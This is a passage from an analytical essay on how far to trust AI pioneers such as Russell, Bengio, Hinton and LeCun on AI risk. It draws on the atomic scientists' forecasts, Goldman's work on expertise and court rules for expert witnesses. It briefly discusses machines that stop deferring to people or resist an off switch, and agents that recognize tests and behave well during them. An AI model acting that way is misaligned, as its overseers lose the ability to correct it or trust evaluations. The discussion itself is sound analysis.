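In its simplest form, Russell's argument against fixed objectives is that a robot certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for people to decide whether it should act, and loses by waiting if they sometimes make mistakes. This argument falls squarely within the theory of rational agents.

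The table also shows a weakness in his solution. A robot that is 95% sure does slightly better by ignoring a person who is right 90% of the time, so a machine that learns a lot about people may stop deferring to them. That may be harmless if its confidence is justified. But the computer scientist Ryan Carey has shown that a machine can lose its incentive to obey if its designers make a mistake in how it represents human preferences, and the off switch is meant to protect against such mistakes. Nobody has shown how to build a large language model that keeps the right kind of uncertainty.

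Even this part of Russell's work borrows from other fields. Economists studied how to infer people's preferences from their choices before AI researchers did. Russell draws on moral philosophers and economists when he discusses how to weigh the conflicting preferences of the many people a machine may serve. He has also worked with psychologists at the research centre he founded at Berkeley. Psychology is relevant because people often act against their own preferences, and a machine that learns from their behaviour has to detect when they do.

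Russell has changed his mind about his own subject. In earlier editions of their textbook, he and Norvig taught students to design agents around a given objective. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, they say that this approach is inadequate when the objective may be wrong, though Russell had already asked in the first edition what would happen if AI succeeded.

### Russell on races, reactors and weapons

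The theory does not cover whether anyone will build the dangerous kind of machine. Russell thinks that companies and states will race to do so because the potential gains are so large. Bengio and colleagues cite him for an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion. In *Human Compatible*, he supposes that AI would raise living standards everywhere to those of a rich country. This would make the world economy about ten times as large, which at the time meant adding about $675 trillion a year. An investor who expects a 5% annual return would value that income, if it lasted forever, at $675 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13.5 quadrillion.

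An economist would object that Russell's figure of $13.5 quadrillion is the gain to humanity, while companies race for profits. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations and that consumers got most of the rest. Two per cent of $13.5 quadrillion is $270 trillion, which is still more than twice the world's annual output, so Russell's conclusion that the temptation is enormous still holds. Russell was roughly right here despite being an outsider to economics, and a specialist's work can be used to check his claim.

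Russell's comparisons with nuclear power and weapons depend more on politics. A company that wants to run a reactor has to show a regulator that a meltdown is extremely unlikely, and he thinks AI developers should have to meet a similar standard. In October 2025 he supported a public call to stop the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. He described this as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not an ordinary ban.

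Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. AI developers have no comparable method, so a strict standard would at present amount to a ban. Russell could reply that an industry that cannot show its product is safe should not sell it. That position is coherent, but it is a judgment about how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits, and citizens and legislators have as much right to make that judgment as he does.

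The comparison with weapons treaties is imperfect because inspectors can look for the large plants that enrich uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. Russell's own warning about open-weight models implies that a treaty could do little once such a file was public. Inspectors might have more success with the data centres that train the largest models, because these buildings are big and use a lot of electricity. Experts on arms control would also know how often countries have cheated, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned it.

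Russell has some experience of diplomacy, having campaigned since about 2015 for a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without human control. By 2025 governments had discussed such weapons at the UN for more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty. He has presumably learned more about treaties from this than most computer scientists know, although someone who has campaigned for one treaty is not a neutral judge of whether another would work.

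Russell, Bengio and Cohen also wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. They argue that governments should stop developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead. The computer scientists explain that tests might miss the danger because an agent could recognize a test and behave well. The lawyers know what a government can require companies to report. The division of labour is clearer here than in the paper with 25 authors.

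Russell is less careful when he speaks in public. He said in New Delhi that companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth, which taken literally implies a one in six chance of death. When he supported the call to stop superintelligence, he relied on the developers' own view that it might well cause human extinction. The heads of AI companies have no track record of forecasting extinction either. It is fair to ask people who admit that a product might kill everyone why they are selling it, but their admission does not show that their estimates are any good.

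### How each man handles the limits of his field

Of the three, Russell relies least on forecasts. He demands that developers prove their systems are safe, and he can make that demand without knowing how likely disaster is or what Congress will do. It rests on the technical claim that nobody can yet give such a proof, which he is well placed to make. He goes beyond computer science when he predicts AI races or assumes that treaties would hold, and he does not usually tell listeners when he moves from technical claims to these.

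Bengio makes the limits of his expertise clear in his papers, where he uses hypotheses and conditionals and shares the work with social scientists. He is less clear about them in his speeches and essays, which reach many more people. LeCun acknowledged his limits most clearly of the three when he told the public to ignore him on jobs, but he made claims about jobs in the same exchange, and he acknowledges no limits when he discusses catastrophe.

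LeCun's advice nevertheless has one advantage over Bengio's and Russell's practice of writing with specialists. Co-authors have agreed to sign the paper, so readers do not learn what objections their colleagues would have raised. LeCun named five economists who had no obligation to him, and within three months at least two of them had publicly taken a view that conflicted with his.

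## The atomic scientists' forecasts and the duty to warn

Most of the AI pioneers' predictions about politics are too recent to check. The scientists who built the atomic bomb made similar predictions about it, and enough time has passed to check them.

### What the Franck Report predicted

In June 1945, a month before the first test of a nuclear weapon, seven scientists at the University of Chicago's wartime laboratory wrote a secret report for the US government on the bomb's political consequences. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without effective international control, an arms race was "certain" to follow once the world learned of the weapon. The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw even.

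Their reasons for these dates were mostly scientific. British scientists knew nearly as much as the Americans, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The Soviet Union also covered a fifth of the earth's land, so it was likely to have uranium.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Burr (2009), in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, notes that American intelligence analysts had not expected it so soon. The predicted arms race also followed. It is less clear when the Soviets drew even, because they tested a hydrogen device in 1953 but did not match the number of American warheads until the late 1970s.

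Other predictions in the report were wrong, including one about physics. The scientists expected it to take about ten years to develop a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months after the report was about that powerful. They were also "certain" that Americans, once they understood such weapons, would support all attempts to make their use impossible. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings.

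The most serious prediction was that an arms race would probably lead to war, but no nuclear war has followed. The prediction depended on the political judgment that fear of retaliation would not stop a government from launching a surprise attack.

### Estimates of the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, the engineer who ran the American bomb project, expected the monopoly to last much longer. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects Groves's estimates and those of several others.

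| Forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | 7 to 10 years | 1952–1955 |
| Groves, October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–1965 |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 1960–1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist, 1948 | At least 4 years, perhaps over 20 | 1952 to after 1970 |
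| US intelligence, September 1948 | Probably about 5 years | 1953 |

The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union, came closest. According to a review in *Time*'s Science section, he thought in 1946 that the Soviets might need only three years.

According to War on the Rocks, Groves wrote in June 1948 that the Soviets would need at least a decade to build a bomb, even if they had the complete American blueprints. He had consulted the industrialists who built his factories, and one of them thought the Soviets would take five years just to develop a component for separating uranium. Groves also knew that his organization controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, a secret that most physicists did not know.

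Gordin thinks the scientists who made better forecasts than General Groves were partly lucky. The shortages Groves expected did slow the Soviets more than anything else. Neither he nor the physicists had allowed for Stalin, who could force a ruined economy to build a bomb however much civilians suffered. Compton knew the physics as well as anyone and was as wrong as Groves. So was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In 1948 he wrote that the Soviets would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called a bad guess.

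Gordin adds that forecasters rarely explained whether having a bomb meant a first test or a large stockpile. Time's *Atomic Age* (1947) reports that the chemist Harold Urey, another Nobel laureate, expected a Soviet stockpile in eight years, or sooner if the Soviets were lucky. After the 1949 test, he told Time that "we were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right". He had been right that secrecy would fail, but a single test neither confirmed nor refuted his date for a stockpile.

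### World government or war

Urey also thought in 1947 that war would be inevitable once the Soviets could make atomic bombs. He had earlier predicted that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship before any bombs fell, but neither the war nor the dictatorship happened.

He belonged to the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired. Another member was Linus Pauling, whose later claims about vitamin C are Ballantyne's model case of trespassing. In November 1946 the committee began raising $1 million to publicize six "statements of fact", which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reproduces. The three mainly technical statements were that countries could now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, that no military defence existed or was likely, and that other nations could rediscover the American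 processes. These have mostly proved accurate, though the first was premature, since the United States then had only about nine bombs.

The other three statements were mainly political. The committee said that preparing for atomic war would ruin the social order, that any war would become atomic and destroy civilization, and that the only solution was international control and eventually the end of war. The Korean War, which began in 1950, ended without the use of atomic bombs, though the committee may have meant a world war. The committee called all six statements facts, which gave the political claims an authority that only the technical ones deserved.

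Einstein called world government "the only salvation" in September 1945, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. By 1947 his committee was saying that nothing less was realistic. Some scientists did seek outside advice. According to Inkstick, a group at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched its uranium, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics to ask what they thought of world government, and more than a hundred replied. Countries never formed a world government, and no nuclear war has followed.

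The political scientist John Mueller (2018) lists such failures, including a 1960 statement by the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow that it was a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Snow was more careful in the speech itself, *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, where he said this was certain only if countries reached no agreement to stop nuclear tests and the arms race accelerated. He predicted that "some of those bombs are going off", whether through accident, folly or madness, but he did not predict a nuclear war.

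In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except underground ones, so it is debatable whether Snow's condition held. The closest event to his prediction was probably a 1966 accident in Spain, when the conventional explosives in two American hydrogen bombs went off as the bombs hit the ground, without causing a nuclear explosion.

Snow said he knew this "with the certainty of statistical truth". If the chance of an explosion is p every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. But how soon an explosion becomes likely depends on p. At 1% a year, the chance over ten years is about 10%, and a 95% chance within ten years would require about 26% a year. The annual chance depends on locks, guards, officers and governments, and Snow's scientific training gave him little evidence about these. It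 may also fall as people learn to handle the weapons more safely.

Szilard's estimate of the Soviet bomb was fairly close, but his forecast of war was less accurate. Szilard (1962) called the chances of getting through the next ten years without war "slim" in *Are We on the Road to War?*. The danger was real, as the Cuban Missile Crisis showed six months later, but the war he feared did not happen.

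### Why these cases give no success rate

These examples do not show how often inventors are right about politics. Mueller chose his because they failed, and admirers of the atomic scientists remember the Franck Report because its best-known forecast succeeded. Calculating a success rate would require a list of all the forecasts such scientists made, including the forgotten ones, and rules for scoring them. Many of the forecasts were also not independent. Szilard helped write the Franck Report and sat on Einstein's committee with Urey, so one mistake about how governments behave could have led to several failed forecasts.

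Mueller's list includes people who studied politics for a living, which weakens it as evidence against scientists in particular. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

Mueller argues that either humanity has been extraordinarily lucky or people have overstated the risk. This argument holds for the boldest forecasts. If the chance of nuclear war had been 26% in every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about one in 12 billion. At 1% a year, it would have been about 46%, which takes no extraordinary luck. The absence of nuclear war is therefore consistent with the claim that it was a serious danger, though it refutes the claim that it was inevitable.

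### Warning without forecasting

Warning that an outcome is possible and serious enough to study takes less expertise than forecasting its probability or date. In 1945, someone could warn of nuclear war knowing only that one bomb could destroy much of a city and that other countries could build one, without the understanding of Stalin and the US Congress that a forecast required. Ballantyne thinks outsiders may investigate questions that they should not answer confidently, and people who give warnings are asking others to investigate too.

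In the opening of the Franck Report, the scientists were careful to say that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, but felt a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger unknown to most of mankind. They asked for experts to study how to protect cities, and for statesmen and international lawyers to study how to control the weapons. Later in the report they were less careful, calling an arms race certain and war likely.

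Snow also thought that scientists have a special duty, "a moral imperative to say what they know". The argument was strongest in 1945, when almost nobody else could give the warning because the work was secret. The public has now heard a great deal about the dangers of AI, but Gordin points out that companies keep secrets much as the military did then. Snow's argument therefore applies most strongly to people working inside the AI companies. Hinton, who has left Google, may still have a duty to speak, but because people listen to him rather than because he has private knowledge.

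A scientist who warns of a disaster has to claim more than that it is possible, because anyone can imagine a possible disaster. The scientist should be able to describe how it would happen and explain why known safeguards might not prevent it. Calling a risk "serious enough to study" also implies that its probability is not negligible, so every warning contains a weak forecast. LeCun rejects even this weak forecast about extinction. But to justify having no worry at all, he would have to rule out every likely route to disaster, whereas Bengio can justify a warning with one credible route.

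### When a rough probability is enough

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a government is considering two precautions. Inspections would cost $100 million and prevent one in ten such disasters. A pause in development would cost $50 billion in delayed benefits and prevent half of them. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if

probability of disaster × share prevented × loss > cost of the precaution

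| Probability of disaster | Average saving from inspections (cost $0.1 billion) | Average saving from a pause (cost $50 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | $100 billion |

Inspections are justified at any probability above 0.1%. People who put the risk at 1% and at 20% can therefore agree on inspections without settling who is right, and a warning may be enough to justify the policy. The pause is justified only above 10%, so a case for it needs a forecast: someone who puts the risk at 5% should oppose the pause, while someone who puts it at 20% should support it.

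Even when the risk is extinction, a rough guess at its probability may not be enough to decide whether to pause. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion, so the pause would be worth its cost at any probability above about one in 800,000. But the same reasoning would justify halting almost any technology that somebody could connect to human extinction. The pause might also let a less careful country build dangerous AI first. The government would have to compare the small probability of extinction with the pause to the small probability without it, and it could not tell from rough guesses which was larger.

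Franck and colleagues opposed an early surprise attack on Japan with the new bomb, and their advice did not depend on how likely international control was. They argued that if control was achievable, the attack would destroy the trust it required, and if it was not, keeping the weapon secret would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead. They admitted an exception to the case for secrecy, because without a demonstration the government might not support enough further research to keep that lead.

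### Objections to the duty to warn

Audiences may hear a laureate's warning as a forecast even if the laureate didn't intend it as one. Mueller quotes Snow's "certainty" but leaves out the condition he attached. Time noted that nobody could check Einstein's statement that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity, and that his committee still seemed to treat it as enough reason for world government. Hinton can say that he is only sounding the alarm, but headlines repeat his estimate of 10% to 20%. Those who don't want their warnings heard as forecasts would probably do better to leave out such numbers, though people may then ask why they should worry.

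False alarms can also do harm, as the advice to stop training radiologists showed. Mueller blames exaggerated fears of nuclear weapons for much of the $5–10 trillion that the United States spent on its arsenal and for the invasion of Iraq. The atomic scientists are not responsible for most of that, because they had asked for international control, not a larger arsenal. But governments can use a warning to justify policies that the person who gave it opposes. A warning about AI could lead a government to race to get the technology before its rivals do.

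The Franck Report said that if countries could not agree on control of nuclear weapons, the only apparent protection was to disperse America's industries and the populations of its big cities. The scientists asked only for a study of dispersal, and they assumed bombs that could destroy a few square miles each. By 1954 the United States had tested a bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so an expensive dispersal plan based on their figures would have been out of date before anyone could finish it.

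The most serious difficulty is that a government cannot work out what to do from a warning alone. Five days after the Franck Report, four other leading physicists gave nearly the opposite advice. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", because they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Like Franck's group, they said they had no special competence in political problems. Both groups knew the physics, but they disagreed about how foreign governments would react and how to weigh American lives against future diplomacy.

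Scientists had a similar dispute about whether to stop nuclear tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* uses Bethe and Edward Teller as its example of scientific opinion that rested on political judgment. Bethe published his case for ending tests in August 1960, and a year later the Soviets broke the informal moratorium on testing. Physicists could estimate how well instruments would detect a secret test, but they could not predict whether the Soviet government would keep its word.

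For the pause, the equivalent unknown is the share of disasters it would prevent. If rival countries kept developing AI and the pause prevented only 5% of disasters, it would barely be justified even if disaster were certain without it. Hinton doesn't need to know that share to warn Congress that AI may escape human control, but he would need a reasonable estimate of it before recommending a pause.

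## How a non-expert can weigh eminent scientists who disagree

A member of Congress who heard from both Hinton and LeCun could not believe both of them about extinction, and would probably lack the training to work out who was right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked what could justify a novice in trusting one expert more than another. He assumed that novices can't rely on their own opinions about the subject and have no time to become experts. That leaves five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, how others appraise their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

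### The arguments they exchange

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can check it and exoteric if anyone can. The claim that engineers can write safety rules without dangerous loopholes is esoteric. Novices can't judge the arguments for such a claim, but they can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point while the other leaves objections standing, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He gives much less weight to how quick and polished the answers are, because a well-coached witness can also give quick, polished answers.

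Russell and Bengio do somewhat better than LeCun on this test. When Russell objected that a robot needs no wish to dominate to resist its off switch, LeCun answered that engineers would add safeguards, but he did not explain why they would find every loophole in time. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. This does not answer Bengio, who worries about more capable systems. But Bengio and Russell haven't shown how closely real models will resemble the ideal agents in their arguments. A novice could fairly conclude that LeCun has not ruled the danger out, but could not judge from the exchange how large it is.

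### When agreement adds evidence

Three of the four scientists are alarmed, but being in the majority doesn't necessarily make them more likely to be right. Goldman argues that a guru's thousand followers, who believe whatever the guru believes, add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people adds nothing to hearing it from one if they all got it from the same source.

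Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. If a scientist is three times as likely to warn of the danger when it is real as when it isn't, a warning triples those odds. An equally informative denial divides them by three. The factor of three is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how informative a pioneer's warning is.

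| What the listener hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One warning | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two independent warnings | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two warnings, the second only repeating the first | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Two independent warnings and one independent denial | 3 to 19 | 14% |

With three warnings and one denial, the listener's estimate depends almost entirely on how independent the warnings are. It rises to 32% if they are fully independent, but is back at 5% if they amount to a single warning, because the denial cancels it.

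A second expert can add nothing even without being a blind follower. Goldman shows that the value of the second opinion depends on this ratio:

chance that the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong

If the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence, even though the two disagree one time in five. If the second agrees 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% when the first is wrong, the agreement doubles the odds that the first is right. Two warnings would then raise the listener's probability to 24%.

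### How independent the four scientists are

The three Turing laureates have worked closely together. According to *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on an internet forum, LeCun joined Hinton's research group after his doctorate, and Bengio later assisted LeCun at Bell Labs on a neural network that read handwritten cheques. They learned from much the same experiments. Hinton and Bengio both began to voice alarm publicly within months of ChatGPT's release.

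Goldman allows that a second expert can add evidence by checking the first expert's reasons and finding no faults in them. Bengio played down his colleagues' warnings for years before he accepted them, so he hardly followed them blindly. Hinton also reached his view partly on his own, by considering how digital systems share what they learn. Russell came from another branch of AI and, long before ChatGPT, was asking what would happen if the field succeeded. His warning probably had the most independent origin, though he has since written papers with Bengio, and all three men signed the same article in *Science*. It seems reasonable to give their agreement more weight than one expert's opinion but less than three independent opinions.

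A shared background affects the value of LeCun's dissent differently from the value of Hinton and Bengio's agreement. It makes people more likely to agree, so it can't explain why he disagrees with them. He evidently reached his own conclusion, whether from the evidence or for some other reason.

Looking beyond the four doesn't produce a simple count either, because the AI debate has a range of competing voices, not two sides (McQue, 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing*). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, for example, thinks talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies already do, so she is in neither Hinton's camp nor LeCun's. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament fell between Hinton and LeCun, which counts somewhat against both.

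### Prizes and reputations

Goldman treats degrees, prizes and professional ratings as appraisals by other experts. They give a non-expert almost no help here, because scientists on both sides shared the Turing Award for the same work. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but he won it for neural networks too.

Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and a famous scientist's reputation can extend well beyond the work that earned it. *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* (Romero, 2023) compares Hinton to Einstein and notes that people value Hinton's fears more than those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about extinction for much longer. When Callaway (2026) asked him about the condition of American science in *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview for Scientific American, Hinton called it "dire" and blamed President Trump.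 He has spent decades in universities and may well be right, but his prizes don't show that he has good political judgment.

Bengio's appointment as chair of the International AI Safety Report is an appraisal that bears more directly on AI's societal risks. The governments that backed the report presumably trusted him to weigh evidence on risk fairly, although they are not the expert judges Goldman had in mind.

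### Money on both sides

Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter with an analysis of research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. A favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored study is therefore weak evidence, because such studies rarely reach unfavourable ones, but an unfavourable conclusion would be striking.

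LeCun has the largest commercial stake of the four. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and DoNews' *杨立昆* lists Huang's company, Nvidia, among the investors. In August LeCun also joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million in assets that invests $1 million to $5 million in young AI companies, according to Stanciuc's *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (2026). Laws that slowed AI down could hurt both businesses.

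He also has a more specific interest. AMI builds "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves, and Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he thinks large language models are a dead end. If he is right, today's leading systems are less dangerous than Hinton fears, and AMI has a better chance of overtaking them. But he was already saying in 2023 that superintelligence would not arrive soon, so the company can't have caused the belief, though it would now make the belief harder to give up.

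Bengio has to raise money too. His non-profit, LawZero, started with US$30 million in 2025 and had passed US$35 million by the time it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports that it began a campaign in February 2026 to pay for more than 200 staff. The 300 million Canadian dollars that Canada and Germany promised in September is a maximum, not money already received, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports LawZero's claim that its non-profit structure protects it from market and government pressure, but the organization will now depend heavily on two governments. Bengio has no shares to sell, but LawZero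 is developing an AI system to monitor other AI systems, and few people would pay for that if they thought AI agents were harmless.

Russell's research centre at Berkeley began in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's donations at $400 million in 2025 and projects about $1 billion for 2026. LeCun's complaint that safety researchers have an agenda therefore has some basis. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to protect its funding, and that outsiders find this very hard to detect. LeCun's own company, AMI, raised about as much in one funding round as Coefficient is expected to give in 2026.

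Hinton seems to have the least at stake. If he kept any Google shares when he retired, they would give him a reason to play the danger down. His warnings also cast doubt on the value of his own life's work, which makes them a little like a drug company's unfavourable study of its own drug. But he gets a great deal of attention for them. The three scientists' interests are a reason to discount LeCun's word on the danger somewhat more than Hinton's, and to discount Bengio's a little too, but they can't show that any of the three is wrong.

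### Track records and the forum essay

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Levy doubts that cases like this will reliably help novices reach better judgments. They certainly don't help with human extinction, which nobody could check afterwards, so a novice has to use the scientists' records on other questions.

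Hinton and LeCun were both right about neural networks, but Hinton was wrong about radiologists and LeCun has underestimated language models. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model, however large, could learn from text alone that pushing a table moves the things on it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding, but the failed prediction is still relevant because his reassurance about AI risk depends partly on what these models cannot do.

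*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* considers how much the three laureates' success with neural networks should count in their favour. It credits them with backing the approach when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, and with persisting from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when little progress was visible. But it suggests that they were right for the wrong reasons. Hinton has said he thought in biological terms because his father was a biologist. According to the essay, networks probably work because they can represent data in a very large number of dimensions, not because they resemble brains. Backpropagation, for instance, has little in common with how brains learn.

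One commenter replied that the brain's abilities may depend on high-dimensional representations, in which case copying the brain was a sensible way to find them. The response was that the pioneers had not worked out from first principles how such networks would improve with more data and computing power. Both points seem right. The brain was proof that a network of simple units could be intelligent, which was a good reason to try building one, but no one could tell from the brain when artificial networks would succeed or how capable they would become.

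The biological analogy that made Hinton famous also does not support his present alarm. He became worried while working on a learning method closer to the brain's, when he realized that backpropagation was better. He changed his mind in response to evidence, which is a good sign. LeCun also deserves as much credit for neural networks as Hinton and Bengio do.

The essay concludes that people should give the pioneers' opinions on AI risk more weight than most other sources, but give any one expert less weight than on most other subjects. Mizrahi challenges the first part of this advice in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices, or even than chance. The 2022 tournament suggests that his claim is too sweeping for AI. The advice holds for questions about what AI will be able to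 do, where the experts had an edge, but nobody has shown a similar edge on questions about what companies and governments will do with AI.

The essay also applies its rule too widely. It would discount researchers such as Judea Pearl and Melanie Mitchell, because their approaches to AI have achieved much less than neural networks. By that reasoning, people should also discount Russell, even though his theory of rational agents is more relevant than skill at training networks to whether a machine would resist correction.

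The split among the four supports the second part of the advice. If the question is simply whether the danger is serious, at most three of them are right, so a member of the group picked at random has at most a 75% chance of being right. Hearing a claim from someone who is right 75% of the time would triple a listener's odds that the claim is true. Hearing one about eclipses from an astronomer who is right about them 99.9% of the time would multiply those odds by 999. Four people are a tiny sample, but astronomers do not split like this over eclipses.

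The essayist describes a friend whose views changed sharply after he heard Hinton, and thinks the friend moved too far. On the illustrative numbers above, one warning justifies going from 5% to 14%. Going from 5% to 50% would require a warning that multiplied the odds by 19.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers call people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly imagines two peers considering the evidence about a crime. One ends up confident that the accused is guilty, and the other does not. Philosophers disagree about what the two should do next.

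On the equal weight view, two equally qualified people who disagree should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, so their opinions should move closer together. A standard example is two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither has reason to assume that the other made the mistake. Kelly thinks that what they should believe also depends on what the original evidence supports. If one of them judged it correctly, that person has better grounds for keeping their view, but should still give the disagreement some weight.

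Hinton and LeCun are roughly peers on how neural networks learn. Under the equal weight view, both should move toward each other, but the view doesn't specify where they should meet. LeCun has given no number, so suppose he puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and Hinton puts it at 15%. The ordinary average is about 7.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.3%. Either way, LeCun would have to become at least somewhat worried. Hinton has less to give up, because he already says that nobody knows. Romero similarly argues that Hinton is worried because of how little anyone knows, not because he knows what will happen.

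Under the equal weight view, people also may not give an opponent's judgment less weight merely because the opponent disagrees with them. If LeCun calls worried researchers paranoid only because they are worried, he isn't entitled to discount their judgment. The same applies to anyone who calls LeCun stubborn only because he isn't worried.

On Kelly's view, the two scientists should go back to the arguments. That is good advice for them, but it helps a member of Congress much less, because someone who cannot tell which scientist judged the evidence correctly also cannot tell which one should stand firm. Kelly's view does let a novice use the parts of the argument that anyone can follow. For example, a novice can see without understanding backpropagation that LeCun's reassurance depends on companies building better test environments than they have built so far.

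On either view, whether two scientists are peers depends on the question. Russell may know more than LeCun about ideal agents and less about training networks. On arms races, all four would do better to consult a specialist than to average their own opinions.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

The public hears only from scientists who choose to speak. Suppose that 10 of 100 experts are alarmed and 90 are not. If half of the alarmed experts give interviews but only one in 30 of the others does, the public will hear five warnings and three reassurances, even though 90% of the experts are not alarmed.

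Scientists who are worried about AI have a reason to speak up. iFeng's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026) reports that Hinton, replying to Huang, said the irresponsible researchers are those who believe AI may threaten humanity and stay silent. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has no comparable duty to speak and may prefer to get on with other work. But public statements can also understate concern, because worried employees of AI companies may keep quiet to protect their jobs. Journalists who look for one famous name on each side also make any split look even.

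The number of scientists who could have spoken also matters. Imagine 40 eminent AI researchers, each with a 5% chance of becoming alarmed even if there were no danger. The chance that at least one would become alarmed is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Hearing that some AI pioneer is frightened is therefore very weak evidence of danger.

A group chosen in advance, for unrelated reasons, avoids much of this problem. The Turing Award committee picked Hinton, Bengio and LeCun years before the first two became known for their warnings, and all three now state their views publicly. LeCun disagrees with the other two, so the count is two to one. Adding Russell would make it three to one, but journalists include him partly because he gives warnings, so counting him would bring back some of the selection bias.

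## How courts, expert reports and open letters handle the limits of expertise

Someone who hears Hinton on the radio has to work out alone which of his remarks come from his research and which are personal opinions. Jurors in American federal courts get some help, because a judge decides before an expert testifies which of the expert's opinions they may hear. In 2026, a judge in California had to decide this for Stuart Russell.

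### Rule 702 and the Daubert test

Most witnesses in a federal court mainly describe what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions if they meet the conditions in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. They must have relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Their opinions must help the jury with a question in the case, rest on enough facts, and come from a reliable method, reliably applied.

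The usual test of reliability comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 Supreme Court case in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court told judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested they might consider whether a theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether any standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. In 1997 the Court added that judges need not admit an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data.

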